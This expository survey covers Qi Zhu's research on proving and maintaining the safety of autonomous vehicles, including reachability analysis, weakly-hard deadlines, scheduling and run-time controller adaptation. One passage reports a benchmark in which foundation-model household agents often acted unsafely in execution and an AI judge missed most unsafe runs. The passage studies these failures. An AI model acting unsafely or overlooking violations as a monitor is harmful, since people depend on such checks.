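# Qi Zhu on the safe design and adaptation of connected and autonomous vehicles

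## The agenda and the problem it addresses

Qi Zhu is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Northwestern University. He works on design automation for cyber-physical systems, meaning the methods and software tools engineers use to design systems in which computers control something physical, such as a car, a robot or a building's heating. Among other applications, his research group, the IDEAS Lab, works on connected and autonomous vehicles (CAVs), which drive themselves and exchange messages with other vehicles or roadside equipment.

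Three overview papers set out how Zhu and his co-authors propose to make connected and autonomous vehicles (CAVs) safe. In *Know the Unknowns* (November 2020), an invited paper for the International Conference on Computer-Aided Design, Zhu, Li and colleagues listed what a designer cannot know in advance about an autonomous system and proposed ways of handling each unknown. Two months later, in *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues used this list to argue where safety analysis must focus, formally defined safety and reachability, and extended the argument to groups of vehicles. In *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a book chapter with Zhu as corresponding author, Chen, Fan and colleagues narrowed the subject to CAVs that use neural networks and surveyed the methods available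 by then.

### One car and its uncertainties

Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road in front of a self-driving car. The car's autonomy pipeline, which turns sensor data into driving actions through sensing, perception, planning and control, has to produce a braking command quickly. Zhu and colleagues identify seven places where something can go wrong. The first is the environment, because designers can't know in advance that this pedestrian will run, or what the weather and traffic will be like. The camera, lidar and radar then add noise. A neural network uses their readings to estimate that there is a person some distance ahead, and the estimate can be inaccurate because the data are noisy or because the scene is unlike anything in the training set. An attacker may also have tampered with the image.

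The planning and control software comes next. It may use a physical model of the car, but a model that is both accurate and fast enough to run while driving is hard to build. It may instead use another neural network, whose behaviour nobody fully understands. The processor may finish the braking computation after its deadline, or a transient hardware fault may corrupt the result. The brakes then apply slightly more or less force than the controller commanded. If a roadside unit detects the pedestrian first, it sends a warning by V2X (vehicle-to-everything) communication, which links a vehicle to other vehicles and infrastructure. That warning can arrive late or not at all.

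*Know the Unknowns* prescribes the same approach to every uncertainty on this list. The designer models the uncertainty mathematically, works out its effect on the system, and either shows that the system can tolerate it or designs the system to reconfigure itself in response, for instance by switching to a fail-safe mode.

### Why the analysis has to cover the whole system

Zhu and his co-authors want to analyze the car "vertically", from the control algorithm down through the software that implements it to the hardware, and "horizontally", from sensing through to actuation and the car's physical response. They think it is not enough to deal with each problem where it arises, for example by making the perception network more robust or the brakes more precise.

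The choice of a control period shows why the vertical direction matters. A control engineer working from the equations alone will usually prefer a short period, because a controller that reads the state and corrects it more often tends to perform better and to be more stable. On a car's limited processor, though, running the controller more often adds load, the load makes tasks miss their deadlines, and the missed deadlines damage the performance and stability that the short period was meant to buy. Nothing is wrong with the controller on paper. It fails because its designer assumed that every computation would finish on time, and the layer below could not keep that promise. (Some of Zhu's best-known work with colleagues replaces the promise with a weaker one, a "weakly-hard" constraint that caps the number of misses in any run of executions.)

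Horizontally, across the modules from perception to control, a module's error rate is a poor guide to danger. A perception network that mistakes a roadside bush for a signpost may not affect how the car drives, while a small error in the position of a lane line can send the car off the road. Distinguishing dangerous errors from harmless ones requires tracing them through planning and control to the car's motion.

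The third extension, from one vehicle to several, starts from a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2017. According to Zhu and colleagues, an autonomous Uber car was going straight when the light turned yellow, too late for it to stop before the intersection. Two other cars had stopped and blocked the view of a driver turning left, who entered the intersection and collided with the Uber car. Zhu and colleagues argue that the Uber car could have avoided the crash if it had had information about what was out of its sight or when the signal would change. A roadside unit could have sent either piece of information, but a car that relies on messages is also vulnerable when they fail.

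The argument is hard to put into practice. The methods Zhu's group presented in 2021 dealt with individual modules and with links between layers. Two years later, Chen and colleagues said the field still needed to develop end-to-end analysis, from sensing to control.

### What "safe" means, and how to prove it

The 2021 paper describes the car by a state x(t), which might hold its position and speed. The state changes according to an equation ẋ = f(x, u, w), where u is the control input and w is the disturbance, an effect the controller does not choose, such as wind. Four sets complete the picture. X₀ contains the possible starting states, X_f the target states, O(t) the states that are unsafe at time t, and W the disturbances that the designer allows for. With a time horizon T, the definitions are:

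- **Reachability:** for every x(0) ∈ X₀ and every w ∈ W, x(T) ∈ X_f.
- **Safety:** for every x(0) ∈ X₀ and every w ∈ W, x(t) ∉ O(t) at all times t.

Under a given controller, the system is reachable if it ends up in the target region X_f, and safe if it never enters an unsafe state. Each property must hold for every given starting state and every allowed disturbance. A car that brakes to a halt and stays there may well be safe, but it never gets to its target, so a useful controller must ensure both. Reachability here means that the system *must* arrive in X_f, whereas the "reachable set" that verification tools compute contains every state the system *can* get to from the given starting states.

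The disturbance w can also make a car unsafe even when its planned path is safe. The planning module produces a reference trajectory that ends in X_f and stays out of O(t), but w can push the car off that trajectory while the control module tracks it. If the path clears a parked van by 20 centimetres and a side wind can push the car 30 centimetres off course, the car can hit the van. The designer therefore has to bound the tracking error before planning, or analyse planning and control together. Either way, the safety guarantee holds only for disturbances inside W, so it does not cover a gust stronger than the designer allowed for.

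A system is safe if its reachable set contains no unsafe state. That set cannot be computed exactly in general, because the problem is undecidable even for linear hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches. Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that is easier to handle and certain to contain the true one. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the system may still be safe. Suppose that the gap to the car in front never falls below 6 metres and that any gap under 5 metres counts as unsafe. If the over-approximation includes gaps down to 4 metres, the proof fails although the car is safe. Chen and colleagues call safety "unknown" in such a case. The engineer then has to tighten the approximation or find an actual unsafe run.

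So much depends on how tight the set is. For a car controlled by a neural network, a tool typically computes which commands the network can issue for the current set of states, then which states those commands can lead to, and repeats. Any slack in one round carries over into the next. ReachNN, by Huang, Fan, Li, Chen and Zhu, limits this build-up by replacing the network with a polynomial plus an error bound, which preserves much of the connection between each state and the command it produces. In one example in *Know the Unknowns*, the set grew rapidly under a method that bounded only the network's output range, while ReachNN*, a faster version of the tool, kept it tight enough to prove that the system reaches its target region. POLAR, a later tool from an overlapping team, approximates the network one activation function at a time, which avoids the heavy computation of ReachNN's polynomials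 in many variables.

ReachNN needs more computation and gives looser bounds as a network's Lipschitz constant grows. This constant is roughly the largest factor by which the network can magnify a small change in its input. Networks with a large constant are therefore hard to verify, which matters for design.

### Designing a controller along with its proof

Engineers can address a vehicle's safety during both design and adaptation. During design, they determine the car's controllers before it drives. Adaptation happens on the road, where a run-time component called an adapter chooses among those controllers, or skips a control step, within limits that keep the car safe.

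Designers have traditionally built a controller first and verified it afterwards. If the proof fails, they revise the controller and try again, possibly many times and possibly without ever getting a guarantee. *Design-while-Verify* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which Zhu co-authored for the Design Automation Conference, puts the verifier inside the training loop instead. The procedure computes the reachable set of the current controller and measures its distance from the goal region and from the unsafe region. It uses either a geometric distance or the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one distribution must be moved, and how far, to match another. It then changes the controller's parameters slightly, computes the set again, and uses the difference in the distances to approximate a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters. The loop ends when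 the computed set reaches the goal and avoids the unsafe states, so the resulting controller is already verified.

The loop requires repeated verification, which is slow for large networks, and it may never find a controller that passes. Wang and colleagues claim a significantly better chance of finding a provable design, and support this with experiments on model-based and neural-network controllers.

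Some driving tasks are beyond a single neural network, however it is trained. *Physics-Aware Safety-Assured Design of Hierarchical Neural Network based Planner* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, including Zhu, 2022) studies an unprotected left turn, in which a car has to cross the path of oncoming traffic. The model's five variables are the turning car's position and speed, the earliest and latest times at which the oncoming car will occupy the conflict zone, and the current time. Sensible driving has three branches: stopping before the intersection if the light will turn red too soon, yielding if the oncoming car is too close, and otherwise proceeding. A planner that always stopped would be safe, but the car would never complete the turn.

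In their example, the conflict zone runs from 4.5 to 14 metres along the turning car's path, and the oncoming car occupies it between seconds 17 and 19. At second 18, the turning car must therefore be either short of 4.5 metres or past 14. But a standard neural network is a continuous function, so if a single network controls the car, its position at second 18 changes continuously with its starting state. As the starting state shifts gradually from one where the car yields to one where it proceeds, it must pass through some that put the car inside the conflict zone at second 18. Training can make the range of these unsafe starting states very small, but only by making the network's output change more steeply with its input. Liu and colleagues measure this steepness by the Lipschitz constant, and state that most single-network planners for such a task are either unsafe or, as the constant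 approaches infinity, much harder to verify.

Their planner makes the jump explicit by using one network, the behaviour planner, to choose among the scenarios and a separate motion-planning network for each scenario to compute the acceleration. When the behaviour planner could choose more than one scenario within a set of states, the verification method combines the accelerations that all the corresponding motion planners could output and propagates the whole range. It also splits and merges sets of states to keep the computation fast and the result tight.

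Liu and colleagues found that the hierarchical planner improved safety over single-network planners in case studies of the left turn and of merging onto a highway. The left-turn model optimistically assumes that the predicted time window for the oncoming car only narrows as the two cars approach. An oncoming driver who brakes late, and so stays in the conflict zone longer than predicted, would violate this assumption.

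### From vehicles to embodied AI

By March 2025 Zhu was presenting the agenda under a broader name. The abstract of his UC Riverside seminar talk, *Building Safe and Robust Embodied AI Systems*, defines embodied AI systems as cyber-physical systems that use machine learning to perceive, analyse and interact with their environment, such as self-driving cars and robots. It describes the familiar difficulties of uncertain inputs, inaccurate models and neural networks that are hard to analyse, and proposes the familiar remedy of end-to-end methods for verification, design and adaptation. The abstract concentrates on perception, planning and control and does not mention the software and hardware layers, although the lab's description of its recent projects still puts "cross-layer" first.

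Later that year, *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), with Zhu as the last-listed author, applied formal methods to a newer kind of controller. It evaluates household agents that run on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Safety rules, such as "never run the microwave with metal inside", are written in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. The evaluation has three levels. First, the model translates the rule from English into logic, and a program checks the translation against a reference formula. Next, the program checks the agent's high-level plan against the rule. Finally, the agent acts in a simulator several times, and the program merges the recorded runs into a tree of possible futures and checks every branch.

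Testing planning and execution separately is useful in much the same way as testing a car's modules separately. In a revised version of the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced plans that were both successful and safe 86.9% of the time, but only 51.7% of its executed runs were both. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 87.7% and 41.2%. Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the drop to low-level action details and to controllers without their own safety mechanisms. That is plausible, but the planning and execution tests used different simulators and tasks, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

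Claude Opus 4.7, used as a judge, missed nearly 83% of the unsafe runs. When the same model acted as the agent and received feedback on its mistakes, SENTINEL's counterexamples raised its safety rate by 10.8 points, while the judge's comments raised it by 5.2.

SENTINEL, however, gives no formal guarantee. Reachability tools over-approximate, computing a set that contains everything the system can do and some things it cannot, so they can prove safety but may raise false alarms. SENTINEL's tree contains only sampled runs, five per task in the main experiments. Any violation in the tree did occur in the simulator, but a tree without violations doesn't rule out unsafe behavior in other runs.

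## Proving safety when control software misses deadlines

A car's controller is a program that runs many times a second, and each run must produce the next steering or braking command by a deadline. Since a busy processor can't always meet that deadline, Zhu and his co-authors look for safety proofs that still hold when some commands are late.

### Hard, soft and weakly-hard deadlines

Engineers traditionally treat a deadline as either hard or soft. A task may never miss a hard deadline, so the designer has to bound the longest time each task could take and provide enough computing power for all of them to take that long at once. This rarely happens, so much of that power usually sits idle. Soft deadlines avoid this waste because a task may miss them any number of times, but the designer can then offer at best a probability that the system behaves well. Zhu and colleagues argue that designs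 with only hard deadlines waste resources, while soft deadlines are too weak to guarantee safety.

A weakly-hard constraint (m, K) lies between a hard deadline and a soft one. It allows a task to miss its deadline in at most m of any K consecutive runs, so under (1, 3) a task that misses once must meet its next two deadlines. A hard deadline is the special case where m is zero, and a soft deadline puts no limit on m. The idea comes from earlier work on real-time systems. Hamdaoui and Ramanathan introduced constraints of this form in 1995, and Bernat, Burns and Llamosí formally defined weakly-hard systems in 2001.

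Feedback controllers can often tolerate such a constraint because a car that goes one step without a new command drifts only a little, and the next command corrects the drift. The same count can also include runs corrupted by hardware faults, control steps skipped on purpose, and lost messages. To rely on the constraint, an engineer needs a proof that the car is safe under (m, K) and a scheduler that keeps the misses within (m, K).

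### A proof that repeats every K steps

The proof has to cover a controller that runs indefinitely and may miss any deadline the constraint allows. In *Formal Verification of Weakly-Hard Systems* (2019), Huang, Li and Zhu reduced this to a problem of K steps. They look for a set of starting states, X₀, that has two properties under every pattern of K runs with at most m misses. Local safety means that the system stays in the safe region throughout the K steps. Inductiveness means that it is back in X₀ at the end, though it may leave X₀ along the way. If both hold, the same argument applies to each following block of K steps, so the system stays safe indefinitely.

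Cutting time into blocks makes the proof slightly pessimistic, because the proof also covers sequences of misses that the constraint forbids. Under (1, 2), for example, it covers a miss at the end of one block followed by a miss at the start of the next.

To make X₀ computable, Huang and colleagues describe it by a single number, the radius of a ball around the equilibrium, which is the state where the controller tries to keep the system. This requires two assumptions. One is that the system is exponentially stable when it meets every deadline:

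‖x(t)‖ ≤ αe^(−λt) ‖x(0)‖

The constant α describes how far the state can stray at first, and λ describes how quickly it then returns. The other assumption is that the controller has a finite Lipschitz constant, c. After a miss, the system keeps applying its last command, which the controller computed for an older state. The constant c limits how much that command can differ from the one for the current state, and therefore how far a miss can push the system outwards. Over a sampling period T, the extra push is at most γc(r_old + r_now)T, where γ bounds the strength of the input's effect, r_old bounds the state when the controller last finished on time, and r_now bounds the current state.

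Each met deadline thus shrinks the ball, up to the factor α, and each miss can enlarge it. For every allowed pattern, one linear program (an optimisation with linear constraints) finds the largest starting radius that is locally safe, and another finds the smallest that is inductive. Each radius is then taken from the worst pattern. If the inductive radius is no larger than the safe one, the proof succeeds. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how many variables the state has, but it rises steeply with m and K. The constraint (7, 15) can require almost 13,000 linear programs and took about ten minutes, though most cases took seconds.

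Huang and colleagues tested the method on four systems with one or two state variables. In the most favourable, where states more than 6 units from equilibrium were unsafe, they proved safety with at most one miss in any 3 runs and a starting radius of 1.947. They could not prove safety with two misses, even in 15 runs, unless they forbade consecutive misses. With that restriction, they proved safety with up to two misses in any 7 runs or three in any 11, but the starting radius fell to 0.962 and 0.352 respectively.

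The proof method itself caused some of the difficulty. If the first run of a block misses its deadline, the system is still using a command from the previous block, and the proof has to assume that the controller computed it at the edge of the safe region. When Huang and colleagues required the task to meet the first deadline of each block, they could prove safety under (2, 5) even with consecutive misses allowed. Without this requirement, forbidding consecutive misses did not help in the other three systems, and even one miss in 15 runs was too many for a safety proof. But consecutive misses are also harmful in themselves. With the first deadline met in both cases, forbidding them raised the safe starting radius of the first system under (3, 8) from 1.759 to 2.741.

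### A worked example

The following system is an illustration and does not come from the papers. Its state x is a deviation from the desired position, and it changes at each step according to

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The disturbance w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the system is safe while the deviation x stays between −1 and 1. When the controller meets its deadline, it applies u = −0.7x, and the deviation becomes 0.5x + w. When it misses, u is zero, and the deviation becomes 1.2x + w.

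Under (1, 3), every start between −0.75 and 0.75 is safe. The worst case is a start at 0.75 with w always at 0.1. If the first run misses, x rises to 1.2 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 1, the edge of the safe range. The next two runs must succeed, and they bring x down to 0.6 and then 0.4. If the miss comes second or third instead, x ends the block at 0.435 or 0.505. Every pattern therefore stays within the safe range and ends inside the starting set, so local safety and inductiveness both hold.

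Under (2, 3), the pattern miss, miss, hit may repeat indefinitely. Starting from x = 0 with w = 0.1, the successful runs at steps 3, 6, 9 and 12 leave x at about 0.21, 0.36, 0.47 and 0.55. Two more misses take x to 0.76 and then, at step 14, to 1.01, which is outside the safe range.

Consecutive misses are dangerous because the second enlarges a deviation that the first has already enlarged. If x starts at 0.75, one miss can raise it to at most 1.0, but two in a row can raise it to 1.3. Huang and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why safety is hard to prove under arbitrary patterns of misses, while isolated misses leave the system time to recover.

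### A grid in place of the assumptions

Engineers often cannot show that a real system is exponentially stable, or cannot find its α and λ. *SAW* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that requires neither exponential stability nor a Lipschitz bound. The tool divides the safe region into a grid and uses an existing reachability tool, Flow*, to over-approximate the states reachable from each cell in one sampling period, once with the deadline met and once with it missed.

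In the worked example, ignoring w, a state between 0.5 and 0.6 moves to between 0.25 and 0.30 after a hit, and to between 0.60 and 0.72 after a miss. With cells 0.1 wide, SAW would draw a "hit" arrow to the cell from 0.2 to 0.3 and "miss" arrows to the two cells between 0.6 and 0.8. After doing the same for every cell, SAW follows the arrows for K steps, counting misses, and discards each cell from which an allowed path leaves the safe region. It then keeps discarding any cell that can lead to a discarded one after K steps, until there are none left to discard. The remaining cells form the safe starting set.

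SAW verified the desired starting states in all six of its benchmarks, taking from 4.7 to 751 seconds. The ball method applied to only four of them. It found no starting set for three, including one with the constraint (2, 5), and a set that was too small for the fourth. The comparison is not exact, because SAW sets the input to zero after a miss, whereas the ball method holds the last command.

A finer grid takes more computation, but a coarse one makes the over-approximation loose. One benchmark passed with 100 divisions per variable but failed with 15. The time step inside Flow* involves a similar tradeoff. In another benchmark, a step of 0.1 took 4.7 seconds and gave a safe set from −1.56 to 1.32, while a step of 0.3 took 1.8 seconds but produced no safe set.

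Adding variables is worse, because dividing each of d variables into p parts produces p^d cells. With fifty parts each, two variables produce 2,500 cells, four produce 6.25 million and six produce more than 15 billion. The worst-case time for the graph search grows with the cube of the number of cells. All six benchmarks had one or two variables, but even a simple model of a car on a road needs about four (two for position, one for heading and one for speed). SAW is much less conservative than the ball method, but this growth confines it to small models.

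### What the slack buys

Allowing missed deadlines frees processor time for functions that would not otherwise fit. Liang, Wang and colleagues used this time for security in *Security-driven Codesign with Weakly-hard Constraints for Real-time Embedded Systems* (2019). An attacker who gets into a car's internal network can send false messages to the brakes or steering. Monitoring tasks can check the network traffic for anomalies, but they take processor time from the control tasks. Liang and colleagues let some control tasks miss deadlines, kept hard deadlines for the monitoring tasks, and searched for the best processor, priority and period for each monitoring task.

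The main test used a subsystem of an experimental vehicle with 41 tasks on 9 processors and 83 messages. The security score compares the worst-case time to detect an anomaly with the desired time, so lower is better. For 40 critical messages, the score was 2.22 with weakly-hard constraints and 2.93 with hard deadlines. For 50 and 60 messages, the search found no acceptable design with hard deadlines, but weakly-hard constraints gave scores of 2.66 and 2.85. The trade-off is that the car recovers more slowly from disturbances. When every monitor ran as often as the designers wanted, the control tasks missed so many deadlines that the system became unstable.

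A year later, in *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020), Liang, Wang and colleagues used the freed time to detect soft errors, the transient faults that radiation, for example, can cause in a processor. A task could either carry built-in checks, which they assumed would catch 70% of errors, or run twice so that the results could be compared, which they assumed would catch all of them. After an error, the task had to run again. In a small example with four tasks on one processor, this extra run made the controller miss its deadline, so the design was impossible with hard deadlines but acceptable under (2, 10).

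Liang and colleagues measured error coverage, the probability that the system detects an error or that the error strikes while the processor is idle. Across 50 synthetic systems, coverage reached 100% with either kind of deadline while tasks used less than 40% of the processor. Above that, weakly-hard deadlines gave better coverage, but at 90% neither kind left room for much detection. The gain is partly a result of the set-up, because they calculated how many missed deadlines each control task could tolerate from its stability but assigned the other tasks' tolerances at random. They also tested a driver-assistance prototype, which they could schedule only after scaling down its execution times. At half the original times, coverage was 46% on four processors and 76% on five, and no design was feasible on three.

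Both papers guarantee that the control tasks remain stable, so that the system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, but this is weaker than safety. In the worked example, without the disturbance, each cycle of miss, miss, hit multiplies the deviation by 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.72, so the system is stable under (2, 3). A small, steady push still takes it out of the safe range. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues object to stability as a safety criterion for the same reason in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (2025), since a stable car can swerve out of its lane before it settles. One of them, Samarjit Chakraborty, also co-authored the 2019 security paper.

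### Keeping the misses within bounds

A proof under (m, K) is only useful if the operating system can enforce the constraint. Ordinary fixed-priority scheduling often can't, even when the processor has enough capacity. *Job-Class-Level Fixed Priority Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems* (Choi, Kim and Zhu, 2019) gives an example with two tasks. One needs 6 units of time in every 11 and may miss two deadlines in four. The other needs 4 units in every 7 and may miss four in seven. Meeting every deadline would take about 112% of the processor, but meeting the two constraints takes only about 52%. Yet whichever task has the higher priority, the other misses more deadlines than its constraint allows.

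Their scheduler changes a task's priority according to how many deadlines in a row it has just met. The task gets its highest priority after a miss, or after several in a row if the constraint is loose enough. Each deadline it then meets lowers its priority so other tasks can run first. In the example, this satisfies both constraints.

To prove that a set of tasks will meet its constraints, Choi and colleagues calculate the worst-case response time at each priority level. They then build a tree of every possible pattern of hits and misses over K runs, and check that none contains more than m misses. If a task is allowed to miss at least half its deadlines, they only need to check that it always finishes on time at its highest priority. According to Zhu and colleagues, the scheduler achieved up to 56% higher schedulability on a single processor than earlier methods, meaning that it could guarantee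 the constraints for more of the test sets. Choi and colleagues also built a prototype in Linux on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, and considered its overhead acceptably small.

Their analysis assumes one processor and a known worst-case execution time for each task. Both assumptions are harder to meet with perception networks, since several may compete for the same graphics processor (GPU) and conventional processors. A burst of images from the rear camera could delay the front camera's network just as a pedestrian steps out. Xiang and Kim address this problem with DART, which they presented in *Pipelined Data-Parallel CPU/GPU Scheduling for Multi-DNN Real-Time Inference* (2019). Zhu did not co-write that paper, but he co-wrote *Know the Unknowns* with Xiang and Kim.

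DART divides each network's layers into stages, assigns the stages to suitable processors and passes the work along like an assembly line. On each processor, urgent tasks can interrupt those without strict deadlines. Compared with existing methods, DART shortened the worst-case response time of urgent tasks by up to 98.5% and let the other tasks complete up to 17.9% more work. It requires urgent tasks to meet every deadline, so it does not use weakly-hard constraints, but it provides the bound on response time that a proof of the whole pipeline would need. That bound covers delays from scheduling and from sharing processors, but not irregular delays in the operating system or device drivers.

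### Where the assumptions bite

The guarantee of at most m misses depends on the execution times that the designer supplies. Xu and colleagues point out that caches and other features of modern processors make these times vary widely, with a long tail of rare, very slow runs. If the designer's figure is too low, the scheduler may allow more misses than the safety proof covers. If it is high enough to cover the whole tail, it brings back some of the idle capacity that weakly-hard constraints were meant to reduce. The soft-error design also assumes at most one error in each full cycle of the task schedule.

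Neither safety proof includes a disturbance such as wind, and SAW assumes perfect sensors and actuators. Under (2, 3), the worked example is safe from every start between about −0.69 and 0.69 when the disturbance w is zero, but it fails even from a start at zero when w is 0.1.

The methods also differ in what they do after a missed deadline. SAW and the security design stop the late computation and apply zero input. The ball method and the soft-error design hold the last command, and the soft-error design also lets the late computation finish. Choi and colleagues' scheduler drops the late computation. An engineer combining a proof with a scheduler therefore has to check that both assume the same behaviour, and redo one of them if they don't. This is a practical obstacle to the cross-layer analysis that Zhu and his co-authors advocate.

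Xu and colleagues also assume that components will sometimes be late or wrong, but they ask how far the system can deviate from its ideal trajectory within a fixed number of steps. The result is a distance instead of a yes or no. The general approach extends to errors in perception as well as late computations. They also use statistical methods to choose schedules that a worst-case analysis would reject as too risky. They defend the fixed horizon by arguing that recovery after a disturbance is what matters, and that modelling every possible infinite future is intractable.

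However, a short horizon can miss slow failures. In the worked example, the run that leaves the safe range at step 14 would pass a ten-step check. Local safety and inductiveness would catch it because they cover all future steps, but so far Zhu and his co-authors have demonstrated them only on systems with one or two variables.

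## Switching controllers and skipping control steps at run time

A proof under a weakly-hard (m, K) constraint has to hold wherever the car is, so it limits missed control steps even when the car is far from danger. An adapter can allow more missed steps because it reads the car's state before each one. Zhu and his co-authors have used adapters to skip control steps, switch between controllers and move processor time from one task to another.

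### Beyond a trusted backup

Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented the Simplex architecture in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control software while the system runs. An advanced controller normally drives the system. A simpler, trusted controller can stabilise the system from a known region of states, and it takes over when the advanced controller risks driving the system out of that region. Engineers therefore don't have to prove anything about the advanced controller, which may be a neural network. But Zhu and colleagues point out that frequent switching between the two can make the system behave badly and perform worse.

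Simplex guards against a controller that might fail. Zhu's group also wants to save effort when a controller does more than the situation needs. For example, the car may be using a controller that can cope with an erratic driver ahead when the driver is steady. The group's adapter can switch to a controller that uses less effort, or apply no control input at all, as long as a safe choice will still exist at the next step.

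### When a control step can be skipped

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunistic Intermittent Control with Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems*, start from a linear system, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), and a controller κ that already keeps it safe. They define three sets of states, each inside the one before:

- **Safe set X:** the states that the designer accepts as safe. A system in X may still be about to leave it.
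- **Robust invariant set X_I:** a part of X that the system never leaves while κ runs, whatever the allowed disturbance.
- **Strengthened safe set X′ = B(X_I, 0) ∩ X_I:** the states in X_I from which a step with zero input also ends in X_I. B(X_I, 0) is the backward reachable set, which contains every state that zero input takes into X_I under all allowed disturbances.

The system must start in X_I. At each step, the adapter reads the state. If the state is in X′, a skipping rule determines whether to run the controller κ or apply zero input. If the state is in X_I but outside X′, κ must run.

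The safety proof has two cases. From a state in X′, the system stays in X_I whether the adapter runs κ or skips the step. From the rest of X_I, the adapter always runs κ, which also keeps the system in X_I. The system therefore never leaves X_I, which lies inside X. This argument doesn't depend on the skipping rule, so the theorem holds for any rule, including a badly trained neural network, although a bad rule can waste energy.

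In the previous section's example, the plant is x(t+1) = 1.2x + u + w, with w within ±0.1, and the controller κ sets u = −0.7x. Under κ, a state at the edge of the safe range, x = 1, moves to 0.6 at most, so X_I is the whole range from −1 to 1. With zero input, the next state stays within that range only if 1.2|x| + 0.1 ≤ 1, so X′ runs from −0.75 to 0.75. At x = 0.9, a skipped step could take the state to 1.18, so the controller must act. At x = 0.6, a skipped step takes the state to 0.82 at most, so the adapter may skip. If the state reaches 0.82, the controller must act next, which brings it back to 0.51 or less.

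Suppose the state starts at x = 0, w stays at 0.1, and the adapter skips whenever it is allowed to. It skips six steps, which take the state to 0.99, and then settles into a cycle of skipping three steps out of every five. It can skip more than the one step in three that the fixed constraint allowed because it chooses when to skip.

The definition of X′ covers only zero input and the input from κ, although Huang and colleagues and *Know the Unknowns* both informally describe X′ as the states from which the system can accept any control input for one step. At x = 0.6, an input of 0.5 could push the example plant to 1.32.

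### Choosing which steps to skip

Because safety is already ensured, the skipping rule can be designed to save energy. If the designer can write κ as a formula and knows the coming disturbances, the adapter can solve a mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, here the choices to skip (0) or act (1) over the next H steps. The program minimises the total size of the control inputs while keeping the predicted states in X′. The adapter carries out the first choice and solves the program again at the next step.

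Drivers rarely know what disturbances are coming, and many advanced controllers have no simple formula. For these cases, Huang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a neural network that determines when to skip control steps. The network takes the current state and recent disturbances as input, and training penalizes it for using energy and for letting the state leave X′. It can learn patterns in the disturbances this way, such as how the car ahead speeds up and slows down.

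Huang and colleagues tested the learned rule, but not the mixed-integer one, on adaptive cruise control in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The following car had to keep a gap of 120 to 180 units while the speed of the car ahead varied between 30 and 50. The underlying controller used robust model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead with a margin for disturbances, applies the first planned input and then plans again. They compared three methods from 500 random starting states: running this controller at every step, skipping it whenever the state was in X′, and following the learned rule.

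When the front car's speed followed a regular wave with a little noise, skipping at every opportunity cut average fuel use by 16.28%, and the learned rule cut it by 23.83%. Skipping at every opportunity saved less fuel presumably because a car that drifts to the edge of X′ then needs a larger correction. The learned rule skipped an average of 79.4 steps out of 100. Checking the state and running the network took 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for the MPC computation, so total computation time fell by about 60%.

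The savings grew as the front car's speed range narrowed, and generally as its motion became more regular, but the learned rule also saved a good deal of fuel when the speeds were completely random. Huang and colleagues suspect that the MPC controller performs poorly in that case because its predictions don't match the real motion. Some of the saving may therefore reflect a weak baseline.

### Several controllers, none of them safe everywhere

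Skipping control steps requires one controller with a known invariant set, and such a set is hard to compute for a neural network. In *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Wang, Huang and Zhu compute an invariant set for each of several controllers and let an adapter switch among them.

The method replaces each network with polynomials plus an error bound, as ReachNN does, but first divides the state space into boxes and fits a separate polynomial in each. In one example, a single polynomial of degree 3 had an error of up to 0.27, too large for the method to find an invariant set. Raising the degree to 7 reduced the error to 0.163, but computing the set took 41 hours. Three polynomials of degree 3 reduced the error to 0.102 and gave a larger set in about 2 hours. The method adds the approximation error to the disturbance,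 so an invariant set for the polynomial system is also valid for the real network.

The system is safe anywhere in the union of these sets, as long as the adapter always chooses a controller whose own set contains the current state. That controller keeps the state in its set, so at least one safe choice remains at the next step. The adapter again uses reinforcement learning to find the choices that use the least energy. If the learned choice is unsafe, a guard rule replaces it with a randomly selected safe controller.

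| Test | Measure | Adapter | Controller 1 alone | Controller 2 alone | Random switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | Safe runs | 100% | 86.4% | 95.6% | 92% |
| Oscillator | Energy cost | 127.8 | 130.1 | 164.1 | 383.8 |
| Cruise control | Safe runs | 100% | 97.4% | 99% | 99.6% |
| Cruise control | Energy cost | 835.7 | 854.8 | 997.5 | 1085.5 |

The oscillator test used two neural network controllers on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system with two variables. In the cruise control test, controller 1 was a conventional linear design and controller 2 was a neural network. Each test used 500 random starting states.

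Part of the gain in safety comes from the choice of starting states. Wang and colleagues drew them from the union of the controllers' invariant sets, so each single controller had to start some runs outside its own set. In both tests, switching saved only about 2% of the energy used by the more efficient single controller. Without the guard rule, the learned switching was still safe in more than 99.6% of the oscillator runs and in all the cruise control runs. The guard rule therefore seldom had to intervene, but safety is guaranteed only with it.

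### Sharing the processor between tasks

Skipping a control step also frees processor time for other tasks. The two methods above don't account for this because they assume the controller has the processor to itself. *Cross-Layer Adaptation with Safety-Assured Proactive Task Job Skipping* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) includes the other tasks. Its adapter receives an external goal, such as running the arm controller every 100 milliseconds, and looks for runs of other tasks to skip so that the processor can meet it.

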